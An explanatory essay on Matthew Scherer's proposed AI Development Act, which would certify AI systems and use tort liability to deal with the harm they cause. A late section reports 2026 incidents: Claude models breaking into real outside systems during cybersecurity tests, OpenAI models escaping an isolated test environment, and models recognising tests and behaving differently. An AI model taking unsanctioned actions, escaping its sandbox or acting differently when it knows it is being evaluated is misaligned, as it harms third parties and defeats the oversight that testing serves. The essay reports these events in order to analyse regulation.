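# Matthew Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act: certifying AI systems through tort liability

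## What problem was the proposal meant to solve?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed the Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA), a United States federal statute, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). The act would create an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove carelessness to win compensation. If the system was uncertified, the companies behind it would owe compensation even if they had been careful, and any one of them could have to pay the full amount.

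Scherer was an employment lawyer in Portland, Oregon, who also wrote about AI. An early version of the article, Scherer (2015), went online at the end of May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the finished text in spring 2016. Conn (2016) reports in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, that public warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew Scherer to the subject. Musk, for instance, had told an audience at MIT in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that some regulatory oversight might be wise. Calls to regulate new technology are common, but Scherer was struck that these came from leaders of the technology industry.

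Very little law on AI existed. A few states had rules for driverless cars and drones, but Scherer found virtually no court that had worked out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. He also found no scholar who had asked which branch of government was best suited to deal with the problem. He thought AI would cause problems for both types of legal tools: *ex ante* measures, such as safety rules and product approvals, which apply before harm occurs, and *ex post* measures, chiefly lawsuits, which follow it.

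### Tort law in one injury case

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost $100,000. One company wrote the robot's software, another built the machine, a third sold it, and a fourth was operating it at the time.

Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the pedestrian has to show that a company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the legal cause of the injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI lawsuits, explains that a company breaches its duty when its conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the pedestrian does not have to prove carelessness, only that the robot caused the injury in circumstances that the rule covers. American courts already apply strict liability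 to certain products, owners of dangerous animals and other abnormally dangerous activities.

Joint and several liability is a separate rule about how much each defendant can have to pay. If the court finds each of the four companies 25% at fault, the pedestrian may collect the full $100,000 from any one of them (the figures come from Justia's *Joint and Several Liability in Personal Injury Lawsuits*). A company that pays more than its share can sue the others for the excess, which lawyers call an action for contribution. The pedestrian never receives more than $100,000 in total, according to the legal textbook Open Casebook. But if the software company has gone bankrupt, the other companies, rather than the pedestrian, bear the loss of its $25,000 share.

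### Why lawsuits might fail

Negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen, and AI systems often surprise the people who build them. Scherer's main example was C-Path, a machine-learning program that analyses breast cancer tissue. Pathologists had suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, together with the cancer cells might help with a prognosis. In a large study, C-Path found that features of the stroma predicted prognosis better than features of the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion.

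Scherer did not see real creativity in the unexpected things AI systems do. People who are short of time settle for a good enough answer, while a computer can search through far more possibilities and isn't bound by the rules of thumb that lead a human expert to dismiss some of them. Companies want systems with this ability because it is commercially valuable. This is awkward for the law because a designer may fully intend a system to do unexpected things without being able to foresee any particular one.

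C-Path is an example of surprise, not injury, and the program stayed within its task. Scherer conceded that unexpected behaviour had so far been limited in this way. A chess program may play a bizarre move, but it is still playing chess. He expected the surprises to grow as systems became more versatile.

Systems that keep learning after they are sold pose a harder problem. Under tort law, an intervening event can be a "superseding cause", which frees someone from liability even though their wrongful conduct helped cause the harm. If the delivery robot picked up a dangerous habit from its experience on the owner's streets, the designer could argue that this experience was a superseding cause, because no designer can predict or control what a machine will encounter after it is sold. If judges accepted the argument, the pedestrian might have no way to recover the loss. Scherer himself said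 in an interview with Conn (2017), in *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that it would seem "almost unfair" to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a system had learned outside the manufacturer's control.

In *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?* (2015), a commentary on Scherer's draft, the legal scholar John Danaher suspected that this gap was not very serious, because foreseeability is only one basis for liability. Legislatures or courts could extend strict liability to AI, or vicarious liability, under which one party answers for the acts of another, as employers do for employees. That is a fair reply, and Scherer's own Act applies strict liability to uncertified systems. More recently, Ramakrishnan has argued in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts could adapt negligence law itself, partly by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product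 law. This doctrine lets a victim rely on the fact that a product plainly went wrong, without identifying the exact fault.

The problem has also proved less serious since 2016 than Scherer feared. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reported no example of a defendant who had escaped liability by blaming an autonomous system. Air Canada tried a similar defense after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants from claiming as a defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it still lets them present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A designer in California can therefore still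 argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, the defense that most worried Scherer.

Scherer's other worry about lawsuits was that people might lose control of AI systems. He distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. A malfunction, a security breach or the speed of a computer could cause either. So could flawed programming, which interested him most because the loss of control could then result from a deliberate design choice. In an example he took from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, a system with the goal of minimising human suffering might calculate that the best way to do so is to end the human race, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Such a system might understand what its designers meant and still follow the goal as they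 wrote it.

Losing general control of an AI system need not be dangerous if the system's objectives match the public's, but Scherer doubted that anyone could define human values precisely enough to guarantee this. He also thought loss of control was a real problem even for readers who dismiss talk of extinction. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and had a massive economic effect very quickly. Stock trades can at least be reversed in theory, but when the harm is physical or very large, damages awarded afterward are not much of a remedy. Scherer accepted that the more extreme dangers, if they proved real, would require action beforehand.

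### Why rules in advance might fail

Regulating AI before it causes harm is also difficult, more because of how people develop it than because of the technology itself. The major hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology and industrial pollution, required expensive facilities and on-site workers. Only large companies and governments could create them, and officials could easily find out who was responsible and where. AI research, Scherer argued, can instead be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

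*Discreet* work needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a reasonably modern computer and an internet connection can contribute to an AI project, even from a dorm room. In *diffuse* work, people may be far apart and have no employer in common, even when they are building a single component. Scherer gives the example of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that volunteers maintain online. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it. Seven listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and two gave none.

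*Discrete* means that different people can design the parts of a system in different places and years without consciously coordinating. A contributor to an open library often cannot know who will use the code later, and developers also buy ready-made commercial components to save money. The finished system may combine the work of many companies, none of which considered it as a whole. *Opaque* means that outsiders may be unable to see how a system works, even by taking it apart. Scherer contrasted AI systems with cars. A car has about 30,000 parts, but its makers, their suppliers and ordinary mechanics all understand how those parts interact. Much commercial software is secret, and companies that build an AI system into their products may miss a defect deep inside it, as may the customers who buy those products.

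AI development is hard to regulate because some of the people involved may live abroad, and a company that dislikes the rules can move its research to another country at modest cost. Lawsuits are also harder to bring and win, because a victim may struggle to identify the most responsible of so many contributors, and a court may hesitate to blame a programmer who wrote a component years before anyone thought of the system that did the damage.

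Scherer did not consider these problems hopeless. Courts long ago developed rules for dividing liability among the makers of a car's components, and a legislature could require companies to publish their code or reward them for doing so. He worried more about discreet and diffuse development, but relied on a forecast that large, visible companies would dominate AI. Danaher thought diffuseness and opacity were the most serious problems. Diffuse development requires countries to coordinate, and their record on climate change and nuclear proliferation gave him little confidence that they would. Scherer also considered a comprehensive treaty a remote prospect. A single state or province could reach only a small fraction of AI research, so he wrote his proposal for a national legislature.

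### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Since both sides had weaknesses, Scherer asked which institution should do what. He wanted legislatures to settle matters of value, such as how much risk is acceptable and whether some military or police decisions should always stay in human hands, because they have the best claim to speak for the public. But they are badly placed to judge technical detail. Only members of the relevant committee hear the experts testify, lobbyists supply much of the remaining information, and legislators have little time. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' campaign committee advised new members of Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Legislatures can, however, delegate technical decisions and take the power back if they dislike the results.

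An agency is the natural body to regulate AI. A legislature can design one from scratch for a particular problem, staff it with specialists and protect its leaders from being fired for political reasons. Unlike a court, an agency can start its own investigations and set standards before anyone gets hurt. But its independence from politics weakens its legitimacy, and critics of the New Deal agencies of the 1930s attacked them as a "headless" fourth branch of government.

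Scherer also admitted a more serious problem for the Act, which is that an agency's two main advantages, expertise and the ability to act early, shrink when a technology is changing fast. Early on, the only real experts may be the researchers developing it, and private companies can outbid the government for them. AI also draws on fields from linguistics to neuroscience whose relative importance keeps shifting, so specialists in today's systems may be poor judges of future ones. Agencies can also be slow to act. A federal agency that wants a new rule must prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite public comment, and by then the product may already have caused harm or become outdated.

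Courts are best at examining the facts of a single case. The parties to a lawsuit can obtain detailed information about how a company designed and tested its product, and judges have long experience dividing responsibility among several defendants. But a court cannot act until someone sues, and its ruling does not bind courts in other states. Companies may wait years to learn even the basic rule, which depends on whether AI counts as a product, which would point towards strict liability, or as a service, which would point towards negligence.

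Trials also give a lopsided picture of a technology. If an investment program makes one disastrous purchase but improves its customers' portfolios overall, the trial will focus on the purchase. Scherer argued, following the legal writer Peter Huber, that judges and juries tend to overrate unfamiliar dangers. Each side hires its own expert witnesses, and a party with enough money can find a qualified person to support nearly any position. In a second commentary at IEET, Danaher observed that someone who thinks the risks of AI are extreme might welcome a bias against new technology, although the slowness of courts would still be a drawback.

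Scherer based this argument on the general character of institutions, not on measurements of how well past agencies or courts have performed. He also acknowledged that courts and legislatures can consult experts too, that agencies do not always use their freedom to act early, and that money buys influence in all three. His case for an agency is therefore comparative. Its expertise may be patchy, but he judged it better than what a jury gets from two sets of hired witnesses.

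The proposal would therefore have Congress set the purposes of regulation, an independent agency of specialists judge whether particular systems are safe, and the courts decide, case by case, who pays when a system causes harm.

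## How would the Agency certify an AI system, and could it judge safety?

The Act would begin by stating its purpose, which is to make AI safe, secure, and controllable by people, with aims that match human interests. Scherer wanted the law to deter people from creating AI that lacks these features and to encourage beneficial AI that has them. Congress would also write a few fixed rules into the statute and leave most other details to the Agency.

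The Agency's Board of Governors would write the rules and hold public hearings on them, and a separate certification staff would examine individual systems. The executive branch would appoint the Board's members, subject to the legislature's approval. Scherer wanted the decision-makers on both the Board and the staff to have training or experience in AI. He also wanted the Agency to follow trends in AI research when it hired examiners, so that it had the right mix of specialists.

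### What would count as AI?

The Agency would first have to define AI, because a company would face strict liability under the Act only if its program met the definition and had no certificate. Scherer thought this was perhaps the Agency's most important policy decision, and he declined to make it himself. His article uses "AI" to mean machines that can do tasks we would say require intelligence if a human did them. He admitted that this definition was "blissfully circular". It is also so broad that a pocket calculator might qualify, since long division takes some intelligence when a person does it.

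AI is hard to define because intelligence is hard to define. John McCarthy, the computer scientist whom many credit with coining the term AI, thought that nobody had a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence. Some early researchers tied intelligence to particular tasks, such as playing chess. But when a computer beat the best human player in 1997, people concluded that chess had not been a sign of intelligence. A statute that defined AI by a list of tasks would go out of date in the same way.

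Many researchers instead define AI as machines that work to achieve goals. Scherer objected that a goal ordinarily means an intention, and whether a machine can have intentions is a metaphysical question. If lawmakers drop intention and count any end that can be stated precisely as a goal, then a simple stamping machine has the goal of stamping.

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best expected outcome. As a legal test, this would cover harmless software such as a chess program or the computer opponent in a video game. It would also miss programs that act irrationally, which may be more dangerous because their actions are harder to predict.

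Scherer left the definition of AI to the Agency because he thought legislatures and courts were even less suited to writing it. The Agency would publish a proposed definition several months before voting on it, invite public comment and review the definition periodically. Congress would then have to ratify it, which Scherer did not require for the Agency's other rules. Ratification would limit the Agency's power to extend its own jurisdiction by redefining AI, which would also extend strict liability to companies that had never faced it. But if Congress were slow or divided, an outdated definition could stay in force.

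### One application, step by step

To get a certificate, the company that wrote the delivery robot's software would first have to test the software under the Board's rules. As long as the company followed them, it would be exempt from the strict liability that normally applies to an uncertified system.

These rules are mainly meant to keep tests in a closed environment. Scherer suggested that they might exclude networked computers, machines above some threshold of computing power, and robots or other systems that can handle physical objects. The company would then have to test its software on a simulated street, or try it on a real one at its own risk. A strict reading of the rules would also exclude today's largest AI models, which run on many linked computers. To permit tests of those models, the Agency would have to allow networks with no outside connection.

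The company then files its application, which must disclose all technical information about the product, including the complete source code, the hardware and software environments in which the company tested the system, how it performed there, and anything else relevant to safety. The Agency's staff then run their own tests.

The Agency would judge the system against standards that the Board had published in advance, so that companies knew what to aim for. Scherer suggested that these standards might cover the risk of physical harm, goal alignment and the means of keeping humans in control, but he set no thresholds. Goal alignment looks the hardest to turn into a test, because he doubts that anyone can define human values precisely.

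If the system passes, the Agency may still limit the certificate. It could approve the robot's software for pavements but not for roads, or only where a human supervisor can stop the machine. It could also attach conditions to sales. Under one rule Scherer suggested, a manufacturer would lose its protection if it sold the product to a retailer without a contract forbidding the retailer to modify it. Customers would then be more likely to get the system the Agency had examined.

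Scherer wanted two shortcuts so that companies would not need a full review every time. A company with a certificate for one use could apply more quickly for another, such as going from self-driving cars to self-flying aeroplanes. New versions of a certified system would also get a faster review, perhaps modelled on the shortened application that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for generic drugs. That comparison is poor, since a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, while companies usually release a new version of an AI system because it behaves differently.

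The Board could also amend the testing rules with immediate effect, and public comment and a ratifying vote would follow. Programs already in commercial operation twelve months before the Act became law would be presumptively exempt, because Scherer did not want to upset the expectations of businesses and customers. The Agency could still create a separate procedure to review older systems that might endanger the public.

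### Can examiners certify a system that surprises its makers?

In his IEET commentary, Danaher noted that strict liability can compensate the victims of behaviour that nobody foresaw, but he doubted that the Agency's staff could certify a system as safe if its own designers could not anticipate what it would do. He was writing about the 2015 draft, and described an agency that would not write detailed standards. In the published article, the Board does publish standards. Examiners could measure a system against them, but unpredictable behaviour would still make its safety hard to certify.

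One reply is that examiners do not have to predict everything a system will do. If a delivery robot cannot go faster than walking pace and its operator can stop it remotely, the Agency can be fairly confident that it is safe without knowing which route it will take. Limited certificates rely on this idea, and they suit a system like C-Path, the cancer program, which surprised pathologists although it only analysed tissue. They work less well for general-purpose systems. A company may sell one AI model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, and a certificate for one of these uses protects the public only if something restricts the model to that use.

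Victims could also sue for negligence if the Agency had certified a system by mistake. But they would probably lose if the system did something that neither its designers nor the Agency could have foreseen, which is the situation that worried Danaher.

The Agency could at least learn from its mistakes. Whenever someone won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the Agency would have to publish a report like the ones the National Transportation Safety Board prepares after aviation accidents. But only a successful lawsuit would trigger a report, whereas the Board reports on accidents and incidents themselves. A surprising accident for which nobody was negligent would produce no report, and a case that the company settled out of court might not either. It would be better to require an investigation of every serious accident involving a certified system.

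Scherer did not say whether the Agency could withdraw a certificate if it learned something new. He also did not explain how it should treat a system that keeps learning after the sale and gradually becomes different from the one the staff examined. Danaher still thought the scheme would probably be better than nothing, although he doubted it would satisfy anyone who believes AI threatens human existence.

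### What source code leaves out

Source code comes first on Scherer's list of things to disclose. That makes sense for software that programmers write line by line, but today's most advanced AI systems are neural networks, and an examiner can learn much less from their code. A neural network puts its input through a long series of simple calculations, multiplying numbers by other numbers called weights and adding up the results. Programmers write the code for these calculations, but a training process sets the weights. It runs the network on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

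In a toy example, the robot brakes whenever *a* × P + *b* × S is greater than zero. P measures how much an object looks like a pedestrian, S measures how much it looks like a shadow, and *a* and *b* are weights set by training. For one object, P is 0.6 and S is 0.5. If the weights are 2 and −1, the total is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the robot brakes. If they are 0.5 and −1, the total is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the robot drives on, even though its source code is the same.

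The Agency could also demand the weights and training data, since Scherer's list includes any other information pertinent to safety. A large model has billions of weights, and none is labeled "pedestrian" or "shadow". Researchers can partly trace how a network reaches a particular output, but they cannot yet reliably predict from the weights what it will do in a new situation. Examiners would therefore have to rely mainly on running the system and observing its behavior.

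For a narrow product, this can work well. Suppose the robot makes 300 independent test trips without hitting anyone. If it hit someone on 1 trip in 100, it would complete 300 clean trips only about 5% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. The Agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 300,000 clean trips. The calculation assumes that the test trips resemble the real ones.

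### What tests of advanced models showed in 2026

That assumption is hard to satisfy for the most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August 2026 report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

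This suggests that the Agency could more easily show that a system was too weak to cause a catastrophe than that its goals were aligned. As systems improve, the Agency would be less able to rely on their weakness as evidence of safety.

The Agency would have some advantages over METR's reviewers, who worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The Act would require applicants to show such material to the examiners if it concerned the product. Scherer did not say how much of it the Agency could publish, and some companies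 might forgo a certificate to protect their secrets.

However, full access does not guarantee an answer. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Even with its own code, weights and training records, the company could not find a single root cause for the faulty reasoning in the incident that worried it most. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards apply.

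The incidents support Scherer's rule about closed environments, since Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used to deliberately allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests, though this is no longer standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 runs, one Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

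Under the Act, a developer whose test reached the open internet would presumably lose its exemption from strict liability, so it would have good reason to check the isolation carefully. Even a careful developer might fail, however, as Anthropic noted in July 2026 that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

Closed tests may also be less informative because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that this may be more common than the company believes. When Anthropic recreated the most worrying incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic was cautious about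 applying the results to the real world.

Anthropic's experiments also raise doubts about the fast track for new versions. In one recreated test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. This was an improvement, but another update could make a model worse by a similar amount. For systems like these, the Agency should not rely much on an earlier version's certificate.

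Some evidence of safety comes only from public use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier Claude model was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Scherer had already written that public operation might be one of the only ways to find out which types of AI are harmful. An Agency that examined a system before its release would lack this evidence. But the Act does not ban uncertified systems, so a company could sell its system under strict liability for a year and then apply for a certificate, using the system's public record as evidence.

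### Would the Agency be independent?

Scherer gave the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as examples of agencies whose leaders the president could not freely fire. This kind of protection from politics probably no longer works for most agencies.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A statute had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired two commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officers who exercise it. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that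 had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal at will.

Scherer's two examples now differ in how securely their members are protected from removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct historical tradition. The energy commission has no such exception, and its protection appears precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for legislators. A new AI agency would have no history to support an exception.

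The Supreme Court would probably find that the Agency exercises executive power, even though it cannot ban a product. The Court treats binding rules about private conduct as an exercise of that power, and the Board's rules would help determine which companies face strict liability. Congress could write the rules itself, but Scherer thought it was badly placed to judge technical detail.

Congress could still create the Agency and staff it with specialists. But a president who wanted the Agency to certify a favoured company's system, or to delay a rival's, could fire Board members who resisted. It is less clear whether the president could fire the certification staff, because the Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint.

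There are other ways to limit presidential control. Scherer's plan already requires the legislature to approve Board members, so the Senate could reject nominees it considered too political. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or a supermajority vote. On a board balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule could force the president's party to win over at least one opponent. Such rules can also slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If the Senate left the Board unable to vote by refusing to confirm new members, the Board could not update its standards, and the staff would have to judge new kinds of AI by old criteria.

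## Who would pay for harm, and would that make AI safer?

If the Agency certified a system, anyone it harmed would have to prove actual negligence in its design, manufacture or operation to win in court. Scherer called this "limited" liability, but damages would not be capped, so a victim who proved negligence could claim for the whole loss.

If every private company involved in developing or operating a certified system is insolvent, a victim who has won in court could ask the Agency to pay the unpaid damages from a public fund. The money would come from the Agency's fees or from Congress. Taken literally, the condition is hard to meet, because the victim could not claim if even one company involved were solvent, such as an operator that had done nothing wrong. Scherer probably meant only the companies that owe the damages, but the statute would have to make this clear.

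When an uncertified system causes harm, the companies that developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be strictly, jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. The legal scholar David Vladeck had proposed a similar rule for driverless cars, under which courts would treat the companies as a "common enterprise". Scherer avoided that phrase because courts usually look for shared offices, staff or funds when they apply it, and the designers of an AI system's parts may have no connection with one another.

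The victim of an uncertified system would win a lawsuit more easily than the victim of a certified one, but might find that nobody can pay, because Scherer proposed the compensation fund only for certified systems.

### When a distributor alters a certified system

Suppose a company gets a certificate for its delivery robot and sells the robot to a distributor. The distributor changes the software so that the robot travels faster, then sells it to a delivery firm. The robot hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost $100,000.

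Under Scherer's plan, the judge would hold a hearing before the trial to compare the robot with the certified version. If the two matched, the pedestrian would have to prove negligence against any company she sued. If they differed, the judge would determine where the robot departed from the certified version, which here is the distributor's change. The maker would keep its protection because its role came before that change. The distributor and the delivery firm would be strictly liable, and the pedestrian could collect the $100,000 from either.

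The delivery firm would apparently be strictly liable even if it had not known about the change, since Scherer's dividing line does not depend on what each company knew. It could sue the distributor for contribution, and it would have a good reason to check the software before buying.

Under the licensing rule Scherer suggested, the maker would lose its protection if its contract did not forbid the distributor to modify the robot. The pedestrian could then collect the full sum from the maker too.

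The hearing would work less well for a robot that learns from every delivery. It might drift from the certified version over several months, with no clear point at which it stopped matching and nobody who made the change. If the judge treated it as still certified, the pedestrian would have to prove negligence. Otherwise, the delivery firm would be strictly liable merely for using the robot normally. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts this risk on producers by making them strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from a system's learning after deployment. Member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

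### What a certificate is worth to a company

Certification is voluntary, so the Act's effect on safety depends partly on how much a company gains from it. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. Without a certificate, a company that can pay the full amount would pay an average of $1 million a year. If victims of a certified system can prove negligence in one case in five, a certificate cuts this to $0.2 million. The company would therefore spend up to $0.8 million a year to have one.

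A company with only $10 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however much harm its system does, so it gains much less:

| Company's assets | Expected yearly cost, uncertified | Expected yearly cost, certified | Gain from a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| $10 million | $0.1 million | $0.02 million | $0.08 million |

If a certificate costs $0.5 million a year, the rich company will apply and the poor one will not, even though their systems are equally dangerous.

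Joint and several liability can partly correct this by making richer companies liable too. Suppose the small company sells its uncertified system through a retailer with $200 million in assets. If the system causes the $100 million of harm, the small company pays its $10 million and the retailer pays the other $90 million. The retailer's expected cost is $0.9 million a year, so it has a strong reason to insist on a certificate or demand a much lower price. It might pay for the certification, because a careful retailer faces little risk of liability for a certified system. Scherer expected joint and several liability to make distributors, sellers and operators examine uncertified systems carefully.

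This only works if someone in the chain has enough money to pay. A small company that sells software directly to customers over the internet may have no rich business in its chain. Scherer did not say whether the chain would include a company that rents out the computers the system runs on, though that may be the richest business involved. The rule could also hurt small developers whose products are safe. Scherer thought that companies facing joint and several liability might move all development in-house, and that strict liability might drive some out of an industry.

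The company saves $0.8 million because four victims in five get no compensation, so the saving doesn't measure how much safer the system has become. If the Agency's review does not reduce the risk, the Act will only have moved most of the loss from the company to the public.

A certificate could weaken a company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $0.3 million a year and would halve the risk. The rich company would buy it for an uncertified system, because the precaution would save $0.5 million in expected damages. With a certificate, the company would save at most the $0.2 million it still expects to pay, so it would not buy the precaution. The Agency could require the precaution as a condition of the certificate, but only if its staff knew the precaution existed and was worth the cost.

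### Companies that cannot pay

The small company in the example is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work well when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, since a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Regulation works better, he argued, when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. He thought many activities needed both.

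AI seems to need both regulation and lawsuits, which supports Scherer's decision to combine them. Developers know far more about their own systems than any regulator does, which favors lawsuits. The case for regulation is that the harm could exceed developers' assets and victims may struggle to trace it to them. But Shavell's argument for regulation depends on rules that bind the companies that lawsuits do not deter. Under the Act, those companies can ignore the Agency, and they gain the least from a certificate.

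In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell also showed that negligence can sometimes keep a poor company careful when strict liability would not. Suppose the company with $10 million can halve its 1% risk for $80,000 a year. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces its expected payments from $100,000 to $50,000 a year, which saves less than the precaution costs. If courts always recognise negligence, the company owes nothing once it has taken the precaution, so it saves the whole $100,000 and the precaution is worth buying.

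With a poor company, the rule for certified systems could work better, but only if victims can usually prove negligence. If they succeed in only one case in five, the precaution saves the company just $20,000, so the company will not take it.

Later writers have applied the same idea to AI. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) starts from the premise that an AI system has no assets of its own and is therefore always insolvent, and concludes that the person or company behind the system should be strictly liable for the harm it does. This gives the victim somebody to sue, but it does not help if that person or company cannot pay either.

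A large enough disaster would make even the richest companies judgment-proof. If a company has $1 trillion in assets and its system could do $10 trillion of harm, the most it could lose in a lawsuit is a tenth of that harm. Suing retailers and operators as well would not cover the rest, and neither would Scherer's fund unless Congress appropriated enormous sums. And if an AI disaster destroyed the courts or killed the people who might sue, the company would have no lawsuit to fear.

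In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still have the money. When a system causes a modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts would award punitive damages, an extra sum on top of the victim's compensation. Scherer's plan includes nothing like this. It would be a useful addition, although it depends on smaller accidents happening first and on courts recognising which of them were near-disasters. Compulsory insurance could also help with ordinary accidents, but insurers have limited assets too.

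### Proving negligence against an opaque system

The one-in-five success rate is invented, and the real rate would matter a great deal. A pedestrian hit by a certified robot would have to prove carelessness and causation, yet even the company's engineers may be unable to tell which part of the training made the robot fail to brake. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) discusses an "AI liability deficit" that involves both the standards for developers and deployers (those who put a system to use) and the proof of causation.

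Certification could make the pedestrian's task easier, because her lawyers could request the code and test results that the company had already given the Agency. But it could also make her task harder, because the company could show the jury its certificate as evidence that it had been careful. Scherer called the protection a partial "regulatory compliance defense", but he did not say how much weight a court should give the Agency's approval when deciding whether a company was negligent. If juries gave it a lot of weight, very few victims would win.

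The Act could borrow a rule from the EU directive. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence the court ordered it to produce. Under a similar rule in the Act, the court would presume negligence. This would stop companies from benefiting from secrecy, but it would not help when a company hands over everything and nobody can interpret it. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

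### Developers beyond the Act's reach

Lawsuits can only influence people whom victims can find and sue. In his IEET commentary, Danaher doubted that the Act could easily reach small, dispersed groups of developers. He guessed that Scherer had chosen joint and several liability to deal with this, since it gives everyone involved a reason to seek certification. But Danaher thought the solution depended on such developers wanting to produce something like a consumer product, which may not be true.

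Scherer expected large companies to lead AI development, partly because of their spending. Google had paid $500 million for the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics companies it bought in two years. He also thought computing power might be decisive. By the estimates he cited, the human brain performs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, roughly 30 times as many as the fastest supercomputer of 2015. Governments, large research institutions and big corporations owned most of the machines that came anywhere near that speed.

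Scherer was largely right about who would build the most advanced systems. In 2026 a few very large companies train the most capable models, and they spend far more on computing than a group of volunteers could afford. Regulators know who these companies are. Most of the companies have plenty of assets in the United States, so the threat of strict liability should matter to them.

But some developers, including several in China, publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. DeepSeek, for instance, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify it and sell the result. Such a developer is publicly known, unlike the hidden developers Danaher feared, but an American victim may have trouble collecting damages from a company with no assets in the United States. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

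The Act would still apply to many of these copies. If an American firm put a free foreign model in its delivery robots, it would be operating an uncertified system and would be strictly liable for any harm they cause. The firm could apply for a certificate but might be unable to give the Agency the model's training data.

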